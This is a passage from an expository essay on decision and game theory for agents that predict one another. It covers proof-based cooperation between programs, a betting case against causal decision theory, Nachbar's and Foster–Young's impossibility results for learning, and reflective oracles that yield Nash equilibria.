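In this model the predictor's copy of A uses the same oracle as the player, so the two have equal computing power and the assumption fails. No contradiction results, because A uses the oracle only to determine whether an ordinary proof search succeeds. The search itself does not use the oracle, although the proofs may be about programs that do. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's post noted that the approach works for problems in which the useful proofs are easy, but gives no good answer when the player can out-compute the predictor or when two players have different payoffs.

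### Cooperation by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one standard version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

A program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then adding a harmless comment to one copy would end the cooperation. It could simulate its opponent, but two programs simulating each other would never finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces simulation with proof. The paper's program FairBot cooperates if the axioms of arithmetic prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and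 defects otherwise. If the axioms are sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

When FairBot plays FairBot, the two programs cooperate, even though each waits for a proof about the other and we might expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists without giving hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

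The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they also prove P. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

- From the two source codes, the axioms prove that if A has a proof, B is true, and that if B has a proof, A is true.
- If the combined statement "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately, which makes both of them true.
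- The axioms therefore prove "if 'A and B' has a proof, then A and B are true". By Löb's theorem, they prove "A and B".

Each program finds the proof it was looking for. The programs may be written in different languages and even use different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which adds the condition that it must prove its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof uses an extra axiom, that arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot fails to find a proof that the always-defecting program cooperates.

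| Program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot receives | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot receives | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

As defined, both programs need a halting oracle because they defect only after establishing that no proof exists. Cooperation does not need one. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and shows that FairBots that stop searching after k characters still cooperate if k is large enough. If k is too small, both defect. Unlimited search therefore removes the need to choose k but does not change the result for mutual cooperation.

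The same argument can end the regress in Newcomb's problem when the predictor and the player are equals. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the player will take only that box, and the player takes only that box if it finds a proof that the box is full. By Löb's theorem, both searches succeed, and the player gets $1,000,000. If the player's rule were instead to take both boxes after proving that the opaque box is full, as a causal decision theorist would advise, the predictor would find no proof that the player will take only the opaque box and would leave it empty.

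No program does best against every opponent, because for any program we can write another that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues also describe an opponent that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with "always defect". Both FairBot and PrudentBot score 1 against it. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, since their setting requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations.

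### The seller with two boxes

Proofs of what an action will yield are of little use if the predictor is usually, but not always, right. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 75%.

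A causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted the first and second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Then

P(first box is full) = p₀ + p₂

P(second box is full) = p₀ + p₁

These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so causal decision theory recommends buying. But whichever box the buyer takes is full only 25% of the time, so the average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. The buyer could have avoided this loss by not buying, whereas in Newcomb's problem the causal decision theorist only ends up with less than others do.

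The loss becomes certain if the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, schedules the sale of the boxes for Tuesday, and offers on Monday to cancel it for $0.20. On Monday, the buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. Causal decision theory therefore recommends paying the $0.20, although refusing both offers would cost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies that causal decision theorists could give, including that nobody could predict such a buyer. This is close to the assumption that no comparable hypercomputer exists in the environment, but it is stronger, because the seller doesn't need a computer as powerful as the buyer. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least $0.05 but loses about $0.055 on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer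 cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost.

The assumption does protect one kind of buyer if the game is repeated. Suppose the seller is a deterministic program of K bits, both boxes are opened after every round, and the buyer forecasts their contents with the Solomonoff mixture. By the error bound for deterministic sources, the buyer gives the true contents a probability of one half or less in at most about K rounds. In every other round, the box that looks better to the buyer is full. A seller would therefore need more than an ordinary computer to stay 75% accurate forever. The bound does not protect the buyer in a single-round game, because the buyer may make its first mistake in that round.

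The buyer might instead toss a coin that the seller cannot predict. Half of the purchases would then succeed, for an average gain of $0.50. But causal decision theory never strictly prefers the coin. The buyer considers it only when the two boxes look equally good, and an extra cent in one of them may break the tie. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Randomising then looks worse than buying nothing, and the buyer chooses a box directly again.

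A causal decision theorist could dismiss the case by saying that the theory was never meant for such situations. This reply is weak because the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists usually count in their favour. It would also leave them without a theory for predictable agents, such as computer programs whose code others can read.

The Monday payment is harder to defend than a similar change of mind in Newcomb's problem. There, a causal decision theorist would pay before the prediction to commit to taking one box, but would take both afterwards because the prediction ends the player's control over the contents. In the seller's game, the prediction was made on Sunday, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

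Some causal decision theorists modify the theory. Under one proposal, an agent may make only choices that still look best once it knows it will make them. No choice passes this test here, unless the buyer can randomise unpredictably. A buyer who expects to take the first box would rather have the second, and a buyer who expects to take neither believes both are full, so would rather take one. Under another proposal, on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan that looked best on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 fee, but not the expected loss when there is only one decision.

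A third modification replaces the buyer's single probability distribution with several and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. One distribution makes the first box probably empty and another makes the second probably empty, so the buyer declines both. The same rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one under every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their case as a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory, but they don't rule out a version modified in this way.

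## Giving Bayesian players beliefs about their equals

The programs in the prisoner's dilemma could cooperate because each could read the other's source code. Players who can't do this have to learn about each other from past moves. When two ideal Bayesians learn this way, each starts with a prior over the other's possible strategies. Each is also part of the other's environment, so the assumption that no comparable hypercomputer exists there can hold for at most one of them, and for neither if they are equals.

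### Two players who underestimate each other

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that gives the probability of each move after every possible history. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) uses matching pennies as its example. In each round, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the choices agree; otherwise the mismatcher wins. The matcher's payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

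| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Matcher plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The game continues forever, and each player maximises expected total payoff, giving less weight to later rounds. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. The only equilibrium in this game is for both players to toss a fair coin in every round.

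Suppose each player believes, with positive probability for each possibility, that the other always plays heads, always plays tails or tosses a fair coin. One best reply for the matcher is to open with the face the mismatcher seems more likely to play, and then copy the mismatcher's first move forever. A best reply for the mismatcher is to open with the face the matcher seems less likely to play, and then play the opposite of the matcher's first move forever.

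If the matcher opens with heads and the mismatcher with tails, both play tails from the second round on, and the matcher wins each of those rounds. The mismatcher has seen heads followed by tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so it becomes certain that the matcher is tossing a fair coin. A thousand more tails cannot change this belief, because the mismatcher gave the matcher's real strategy a prior of zero. Every move is equally good against a fair coin, so the mismatcher has no reason to stop playing tails.

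A best reply depends on what a player learns, but none of the three anticipated strategies does. Allowing coins of every bias doesn't help. With a uniform prior over the bias, each player forecasts by Laplace's rule and plays the best reply to the forecast, so neither behaves like a coin. Game theorists call this kind of learning fictitious play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, likens it to a contest in which both players are sure of being the more sophisticated one. In effect, each player wrongly assumes that the other is not a comparable reasoner.

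### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, identify a condition under which such players do learn. They assume that each player knows their own payoffs, sees every move and plays a best reply to their beliefs. They also assume a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. The players' forecasts of future play then become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

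A small grain of truth is enough for the same reason that the Solomonoff mixture has a bounded error. If a player gives the true strategy a prior probability of one in a million, the player's total log loss is at most about 20 bits higher than that of someone who knew the strategy.

The survey article *Belief Learning* cautions that a repeated game may have many equilibria, and that these need not consist of the same single-round equilibrium repeated. It also cautions that players learn only about what happens, so a player may remain wrong forever about how the opponent would respond to a move that nobody makes.

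Kalai and Lehrer give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) also discusses. Let g(t) be the grim-trigger strategy that cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever, or starts defecting forever earlier if anyone defects. The strategy g(∞) never defects first.

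As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each player assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to g(∞), 1/4 to g(0), 1/8 to g(1), 1/16 to g(2) and so on, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. We measure each option by its gain over permanent mutual defection, which gives each player 1 per round.

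- Defecting at once gains 2 if the opponent cooperates in the first round, which has a probability of 3/4, and nothing otherwise. The expected gain is 1.5.
- Cooperating until the opponent defects gains 1 per round against g(∞), a discounted total of 10, with probability 1/2. Against the other strategies the player gains 1 per round at first and then loses 1 when the opponent defects. With this prior, those gains and losses cancel exactly on average, so the expected gain is 5.

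Cooperating until the opponent defects is therefore better than defecting at once. It is also better than planning to defect later, because every cooperative round raises the probability of g(∞), from 1/2 at the start to 2/3 after one round, 4/5 after two and 99.9% after ten. If both players have this prior, both play g(∞) and cooperate forever. Each player's prior gives the other's strategy a probability of 1/2, so both priors contain a grain of truth.

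If each round counts for half as much as the one before, the expected gain from continued cooperation falls to 1. Both players then defect at once, which is the strategy g(0), to which each had given a probability of 1/4. Other priors may make it best to cooperate for some fixed number of rounds, but the best reply is always a grim-trigger strategy. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best reply must do the same.

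Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if we add even one strategy, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who thinks the opponent may be playing tit-for-tat may want to cooperate again after a defection, which no grim-trigger strategy does.

### Classes that are too small or too large

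Solving the grain of truth problem requires a class of strategies that is reasonably large and includes the best replies of players whose beliefs range over it. A single Nash equilibrium meets the second requirement trivially if each player is certain of the other's strategy from the start. But assuming this certainty leaves the players nothing to learn and doesn't explain how they came to expect that equilibrium.

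An obvious candidate is the class of all computable strategies. Suppose the matcher gives each of them a positive probability, and suppose some program s is a best reply to this belief. The mismatcher could run s and always play the opposite face, so that s loses every round. This strategy is also a program, so the matcher's prior gives it positive probability (a "grain of truth") and the matcher would learn to predict it. A player who predicts the opponent's moves and plays a best reply would not keep losing, so s cannot be a best reply. The matcher's best reply is therefore uncomputable and lies outside the class, just as AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class.

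The same problem arises under a tighter limit on the class of strategies. If each player believes that the other remembers at most k rounds, a best reply in games such as matching pennies must remember more than k rounds. Nachbar points out that adding more complicated strategies to the class makes the best reply more complicated too.

We could instead admit every strategy, computable or not. The class then contains all the best replies, but no prior over it lets a player learn to predict every opponent. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many of the uncountably many strategies. That alone doesn't rule out learning, because a player can learn a coin's bias even though there are uncountably many possible biases. But Nachbar shows, as in Putnam's proof, that for every belief about the opponent, some strategy makes the forecast wrong by at least one half in every round.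 A Bayesian facing this strategy would still have a best reply and update correctly, but would never learn to predict the opponent.

### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

The class we want would have to lie between these extremes. Nachbar published a theorem in 1997 that rules out many such classes, and generalised it in 2005. Suppose each player has a set of strategies that the other anticipates. Nachbar considers the following conditions on these sets and on the players' beliefs.

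- **Learnability:** if both players use strategies from their sets, each learns to forecast the other's next move about as well as someone who knew the other's strategy.
- **Caution:** if a set contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the strategy that plays heads whenever the original plays tails and vice versa.
- **Symmetry:** if one player's set contains a strategy, the other's set contains a counterpart that follows the same rule with the moves relabelled.
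- **Purity:** if a set contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains a deterministic strategy that uses only moves to which the original gives at least some fixed minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player's set contains a best reply to that player's own beliefs.

The 2005 theorem combines caution, symmetry and purity into a somewhat weaker condition called CSP. In repeated matching pennies, no combination of beliefs and strategy sets satisfies learnability, CSP and consistency together, however patient the players are.

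The proof begins with any deterministic strategy s in the matcher's set. Nachbar calls the mismatcher's strategy that always plays the opposite face to s its "evil twin". Symmetry and caution ensure that the evil twin is in the mismatcher's set. If the players use these two strategies, learnability means the matcher eventually forecasts the evil twin's moves with near certainty. A matcher who continued with s would then expect to lose 1 per round for a long time, but could expect 0 by tossing a coin. So s is not a best reply to the matcher's beliefs.

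The matcher's set cannot contain a best reply that randomises either. A best reply randomises only between equally good moves, so any deterministic strategy that picks one of those moves each time is also a best reply. Purity would put such a strategy in the set, but we have just shown that no deterministic strategy in the set is a best reply. The set therefore contains no best reply, and consistency fails.

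The theorem holds at every level of patience for any game in which being foreseen lowers both players' payoffs enough. This is the case if the most each player can guarantee when the opponent foresees every move is less than the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold a player who knows the opponent's probabilities. In matching pennies, these payoffs are −1 and 0. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also meet this condition. The theorem applies to other games too if the players are impatient enough and neither has a move that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. Defecting is such a move in the prisoner's dilemma, so the grim-trigger example does not contradict the theorem.

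The problem remains when players settle for nearly best replies. The 2003 paper extends the result to players who accept any strategy that stays within a small margin of the best as the game goes on.

In some games the evil twin is an exact copy. Nachbar describes a game in which each player gets 0 if both play X, 1 if both play Y, and 9 or 10 if they choose differently. A deterministic player who meets an exact copy always makes the same move as the copy and never gets more than 1 in a round. But a best reply to any forecast has an expected payoff of at least 5. So no deterministic strategy can be a best reply to beliefs that would let its user learn to predict a copy. Nachbar concludes that it is paradoxical to require rational players to consider it possible that their opponent will use a strategy that is optimal for themselves, if considering a strategy possible means being able to learn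 to predict it.

### Foster and Young's uncertain payoffs

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether players with less diverse beliefs could learn to predict each other. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved a result that covers all priors and all rules for learning from past moves. They add a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. The amounts come from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2 and stay fixed once play begins. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only their own payoffs.

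Foster and Young say a player learns to predict if the average squared difference between the player's forecasts and the opponent's actual probabilities tends to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. They prove that if λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. Both results hold with probability 1 for perfectly rational players with any discount rate.

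The reason is easiest to see if the players care only about the current round. Suppose both players forecast well and the matcher is certain to play heads. The mismatcher foresees this and plays tails. The matcher foresees that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it was certain to play heads. So if both players forecast well, at least one of them must randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when the two moves have exactly the same expected payoff.

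Suppose the matcher's payoff for two heads is 1.003 instead of 1, and the other payoffs are unchanged. The matcher is then indifferent only if the forecast probability of heads is exactly 2/4.003, or about 0.49963. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so the matcher could have reached only finitely many forecasts. These forecasts cannot have been adjusted to fit the matcher's payoffs, because those payoffs carry no information about the mismatcher's. If the payoff is drawn from a continuous distribution, the chance that it makes the matcher indifferent at one of these forecasts is zero.

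With probability 1, then, neither of these short-sighted players ever randomises, and one of them loses every round. The loser gave the opponent's actual move a probability of at most about one half, although the opponent was certain to make it. The contrary machine causes the same error in an ideal predictor, but here neither player has to out-compute the other.

Patient players might avoid randomising by following a more complicated pattern of threats and rewards. Most of Foster and Young's proof deals with this possibility. They show that if both players learned to predict, there would have to be arbitrarily long stretches in which both randomised in every round. This would again require the payoffs to satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero.

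Play can still look orderly from outside. In fictitious play, for example, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails in matching pennies approach those of the equilibrium. A player's forecasts can also be reasonable. As *Belief Learning* explains, a move that follows with certainty from the opponent's private payoffs can look random to someone who doesn't know them. A forecast near one half may then be the best available, even though it is a poor forecast of this particular opponent's move.

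### Which condition to give up

To model equals in a game like matching pennies, a theorist has to drop at least one of Nachbar's conditions. Dropping consistency brings back players who each anticipate only opponents simpler than themselves. This may be acceptable if only long-run behaviour matters, since some variants of fictitious play converge to equilibrium in many games, but the players still lack correct beliefs about their equals.

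Without learnability, players lose the main reason to have a prior over their opponent's strategies, though a weaker form of it may be enough. Norman (2022) argues that convergence to equilibrium requires players to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the anticipated sets. He shows that this weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

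Nachbar would prefer to keep consistency and learnability and weaken the diversity condition instead. He suggests that prudent players would consider payoffs when deciding which strategies to anticipate, whereas his condition depends only on how complicated the strategies are.

Purity is the natural part of the diversity condition to give up. Symmetry is much of what makes the players equals, and without caution a player could fail to notice that the opponent is following a familiar rule with heads and tails swapped. The justification for purity is weaker. It assumes that a strategy should become simpler when we remove its coin tosses, which is true of an ordinary program that occasionally tosses a coin but may fail for a player who randomises only when two moves are equally good. That player has to recognise an exact tie before replacing the coin toss with a fixed choice, and ties are what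 make AIXI so hard to compute. The deterministic version can therefore be harder to compute than the random one, and need not belong to the same class. A shared reflective oracle uses this possibility to provide a class that contains every computable strategy and also the best replies.

Allowing mixed strategies does not overcome Foster and Young's result, because their players are never exactly indifferent between moves and so never randomise. This obstacle disappears if the payoffs are common knowledge, since each player can then take the other's payoffs into account when forecasting. If the payoffs must stay private, the theorist can let players randomise when two moves are almost equally good. Foster and Young's proof does not apply to such players because it requires exact optimisation.

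## Replacing the assumption with a shared reflective oracle

Giving a reasoner a stronger halting oracle does not remove the need to assume that its environment contains no equally powerful reasoners. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that, for a halting oracle of any level, a Solomonoff-style mixture over the environments that use it makes predictions that no machine with the same oracle can compute.

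A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering questions about machines that consult the oracle, and by giving some answers at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced it so that game theory could treat players as ordinary parts of the world. If all the reasoners in a world share one such oracle, they can hold correct beliefs about each other, and theorists no longer have to assume that the environment contains no comparable hypercomputer.

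### The query and the rule for answers

The machines in this theory are programs that can toss coins and query the oracle. A query asks whether a machine T, run on an input x, outputs 1 with probability above a fraction p. The oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Suppose T is certain to output either 0 or 1, and let q be its probability of outputting 1. The oracle is reflective if it obeys this rule for every query:

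- If p is below q, it returns 1.
- If p is above q, it returns 0.
- If p equals q, it may return either, with any probability.

For example, a machine that tosses two coins and outputs 1 only if both land heads has q = 0.25. The oracle must return 1 when p is 0.2 and 0 when p is 0.3, but it may return either when p is exactly 0.25. Each call is independent, so repeating the query at p = 0.25 may produce different answers.

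A program can use the oracle to find q by repeated halving. It first tries p = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries confine q to an interval of width 1/1024. No finite number of queries determines q exactly, and Wyeth and colleagues point out that this is why diagonal arguments don't rule out the oracle.

### The machine that contradicts itself

We can write a machine T that queries the oracle about whether T itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs the digit that the answer implies is less likely. T can make this query because a program can obtain its own source code by a standard technique.

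Let a be the probability that the oracle returns 1. T outputs 1 only when the oracle returns 0, so T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If 1 − a were above 1/2, the rule would require a = 1, and 1 − a would be 0.
- If 1 − a were below 1/2, the rule would require a = 0, and 1 − a would be 1.
- The only value left is 1 − a = 1/2. The query is then exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may randomise, and a = 1/2 is consistent.

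Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. If T used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning would force T to output 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle to return 1 with probability 0.7. A halting oracle cannot randomise like this because its answers are fixed.

### Why such an oracle exists

The rule has to hold for every query at once, including queries about machines that themselves query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some set of answers satisfies it.

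Imagine two infinite tables. One lists a probability of returning 1 for every query, and the other lists a value for every machine, which is meant to be its probability of outputting 1. We fill in both tables arbitrarily and then revise them. To revise an answer, we compare the machine's value with p and apply the rule. To revise a machine's value, we look one step ahead:

- If the machine stops, its value is its output, 1 or 0.
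- If it takes an ordinary step, it gets the value of the machine in its new state.
- If it tosses a coin, it gets the average of the values of its two possible next states.
- If it queries the oracle, it gets the same kind of average, weighted by the probability that the first table lists for that query.

If a pair of tables needs no revision, its answers form a reflective oracle. Such a pair exists by Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The theorem requires the permitted revisions of any pair of tables to form a convex set, so anything between two permitted revisions must also be permitted. If the oracle had to return a definite 0 or 1 at the threshold, the permitted answers would be two separate points and the proof would fail. Randomising allows every probability between 0 and 1, much as a correct poll became possible when only some of the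 voters deserted at exactly 50%.

The proof does not construct an oracle, and it does not show that there is only one. In fact there are many.

### From the oracle to a Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, without simulating anything. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected payoffs of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

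(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The probability that E outputs 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle once about E, with p = 1/2, and takes the action that the oracle returns. For example, if action 0 is worth 1 and action 1 is worth 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes action 0, the better one. The program for E may describe a world that contains other agents of the same kind. This causes no infinite regress, because each of them also makes only one query.

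In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let m be the probability that the mismatcher plays heads. For the matcher, heads is worth m and tails is worth 1 − m, so the matcher's E outputs 1 with probability m. The matcher is therefore asking the oracle whether the mismatcher is more likely to play heads. Likewise, the mismatcher is asking whether the matcher is more likely to play tails. If m were above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads, so the mismatcher would always play tails and m would be 0. Assuming m is below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. Both players must therefore play heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

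Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the rule for their queries. They also prove that for every equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. For example, if two drivers have to choose a side of the road, one oracle leads both to keep left and another leads both to keep right.

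Because these agents follow causal decision theory, each treats the others' choices as fixed. The only equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so they defect whichever reflective oracle they share. FairBots, which reason about each other's source code, cooperate in the same game.

### A class that contains its own best replies

A shared reflective oracle also solves the grain of truth problem. The construction has four steps.

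We can list every machine that uses the oracle, because each is a finite program. The list includes machines that sometimes run forever without choosing a move, because no program can pick out just the ones that always halt.

**Completing machines that may not halt.** Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers queries about it as if it output 1 with some definite probability q between 0.3 and 0.5. We take q as the machine's probability of playing 1, and a program can find it by binary search, using oracle queries instead of running the machine. This turns every machine on the list into a proper strategy. Machines that always halt keep their own probabilities, so the class contains every computable strategy.

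**Finding a mixture inside the class.** The forecasts of the ordinary Solomonoff mixture lie outside its own class. Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a machine Q that knows its own source code. Let π(h) be the probability that strategy π gives to its own past moves in history h, let w(π) be the weight of π, and let ζ (the Greek letter zeta) be the completed version of Q. Then Q chooses move a with probability

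Q(a | h) = Σ w(π) × [π(h) / ζ(h)] × π(a | h)

The denominator ζ(h) depends on Q's own earlier forecasts. Q gets these by querying the oracle about itself and never has to run itself. It can then approach the whole sum from below, which is enough to sample a move. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the oracle supplies the rest, so ζ(a | h) is at least as large as Q(a | h). Multiplying both sides by ζ(h) shows that, for every strategy in the class and every history,

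ζ(h) ≥ w(π) × π(h)

So ζ belongs to the class, and a player who forecasts with it has the usual bound on total loss against every strategy in the class.

**Finding the best reply.** Suppose a player believes that the others follow ζ. Later rewards count for less, so a machine with the oracle can estimate the value of each move to any precision by looking far enough ahead. The estimates may never settle whether two moves are tied, so the player compares them with a single query, as in the one-round game. If one is better, the oracle returns it. If they are tied, the oracle may randomise, and either move will do. With more than two moves, the player compares each new one with the best so far. A machine with the oracle can therefore compute a best reply, so that reply belongs to the class.

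Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic best reply always exists too, but that machines with the oracle typically cannot compute it.

Applying the construction to environments instead of strategies gives reflective AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this agent as having the same level of incomputability as the environments in its hypothesis class. Its learning problem remains realizable when the environment contains other agents like it, unlike that of ordinary AIXI.

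### What happens to the contrary source

The machine that prints whichever digit an ideal predictor gives the lower probability can now belong to the predictor's hypothesis class. At each step, the machine queries the oracle on whether the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the machine's program is K bits long, the error bound limits the predictor's expected loss to K bits more than that of a forecaster who knows the program.

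Whenever the forecast differs from one half, the next digit is certain, so the informed forecaster loses nothing while the predictor loses more than one bit. This therefore happens fewer than K times on average. At all other steps, the forecast is exactly one half and the oracle may randomise. The bound also limits the total bias of the oracle's answers, so a source designed to defeat the predictor behaves almost like a fair coin.

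Kusum uses the same closure property to prove a guarantee that ordinary Solomonoff prediction lacks. Suppose every even-numbered digit in a sequence copies the one before it, while the odd-numbered digits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the ordinary Solomonoff mixture may never fully learn to predict the copies, although a version that rescales its forecasts to sum to one does learn to predict them.

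The reflective predictor learns them. Its class includes a hypothesis that follows the copying rule on even digits and repeats the predictor's own forecasts on odd ones, because a machine with the oracle can calculate those forecasts. The hypothesis and the predictor have equal losses on the odd digits, so the usual bound applies to the even digits alone. If a k-bit program specifies the rule, the squared errors on the even digits add up to at most 0.35 × (k + C), where C is a constant. The result extends to rules that give only a range, such as "the chance of a 1 is between 20% and 30%". The predictor's forecasts then approach the permitted range, whatever the rest of the process does.

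The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence, though in a weaker sense than the one Oakes ruled out. The impossibility proof relies on separating forecasts just below one half from those just above. Kusum's test can't do this because it weights the days by a continuous function of the forecast.

### Learning to play a known game

Leike and colleagues prove that machines with the oracle can play a Nash equilibrium of any computable game if the players know one another's strategies. Each player's strategy is the best reply even after moves that nobody actually makes.

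Learning is harder because the players start with only a prior. Wyeth and colleagues apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to a repeated game with computable payoffs. Each player believes that the others follow ζ and plays a best reply, so the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. With probability 1, for any margin ε, play eventually stays close to an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads and tails at random and about equally often, although Bayesian reasoning does not require a player to randomise.

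Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, and the later one corrects the earlier on several points. The 2016 paper stated that the convergence result for known games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer, but did not construct the class of strategies or prove that it met their conditions. It also claimed that every player had to know that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues supply the proof and show that the players do not need this knowledge.

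They also tighten the definition of the oracle. When a machine might not halt, the earlier definition allowed the oracle to randomise anywhere in the resulting gap, such as between 0.3 and 0.5. The halving search could then end at a different number each time, so the completed probability had to be an average of the results. The stricter rule gives a single value of q and extends to machines with more than two outputs. They make a further correction for priors whose weights add up to less than 1, as Solomonoff weights do. The 2016 paper called this shortfall unimportant, but it matters for players who must draw a hypothesis at random.

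### Learning an unknown game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, scored as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by switching strategy alone, the matcher to always playing heads or the mismatcher to the opposite of the matcher's pattern.

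Neither player changes, because each has a prior that gives high probability to a world where any departure from the current pattern means a reward of 0 forever, and an average of 1/3 looks better than that. Both priors give the true environment a positive probability, and both players correctly predict the results of following the pattern. But they never collect the evidence that would correct their beliefs about departing from it. A mismatcher that knew the payoff table would know that tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent.

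Players can overcome this problem with Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then updates its beliefs and draws again. It has to follow each draw long enough for the plan to produce most of its value. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first 44 rounds carry 99% of the total weight. The true environment keeps coming up in the draws, so the player keeps trying what would be best in it, even if its other hypotheses make that look dangerous.

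If all players use Thompson sampling over the class of environments that machines with the oracle can generate, the probability that each is within ε of a best reply tends to 1. Leike gives the full proof in his thesis. The players don't need to know how many others there are, or even that there are any. Each needs a prior whose weights sum to exactly 1 and which a machine with the oracle can compute, because otherwise a draw may fail to produce any environment.

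The result is weaker than the one for players who know each other's strategies. The players may still reply badly to moves that never occur, and they no longer maximise expected reward under their own beliefs. "Best reply" here means the best that is still possible from the player's present position. A player permanently ruined by a reckless experiment therefore counts as playing optimally, because it has nothing left to gain.

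### Which impossibility conditions fail

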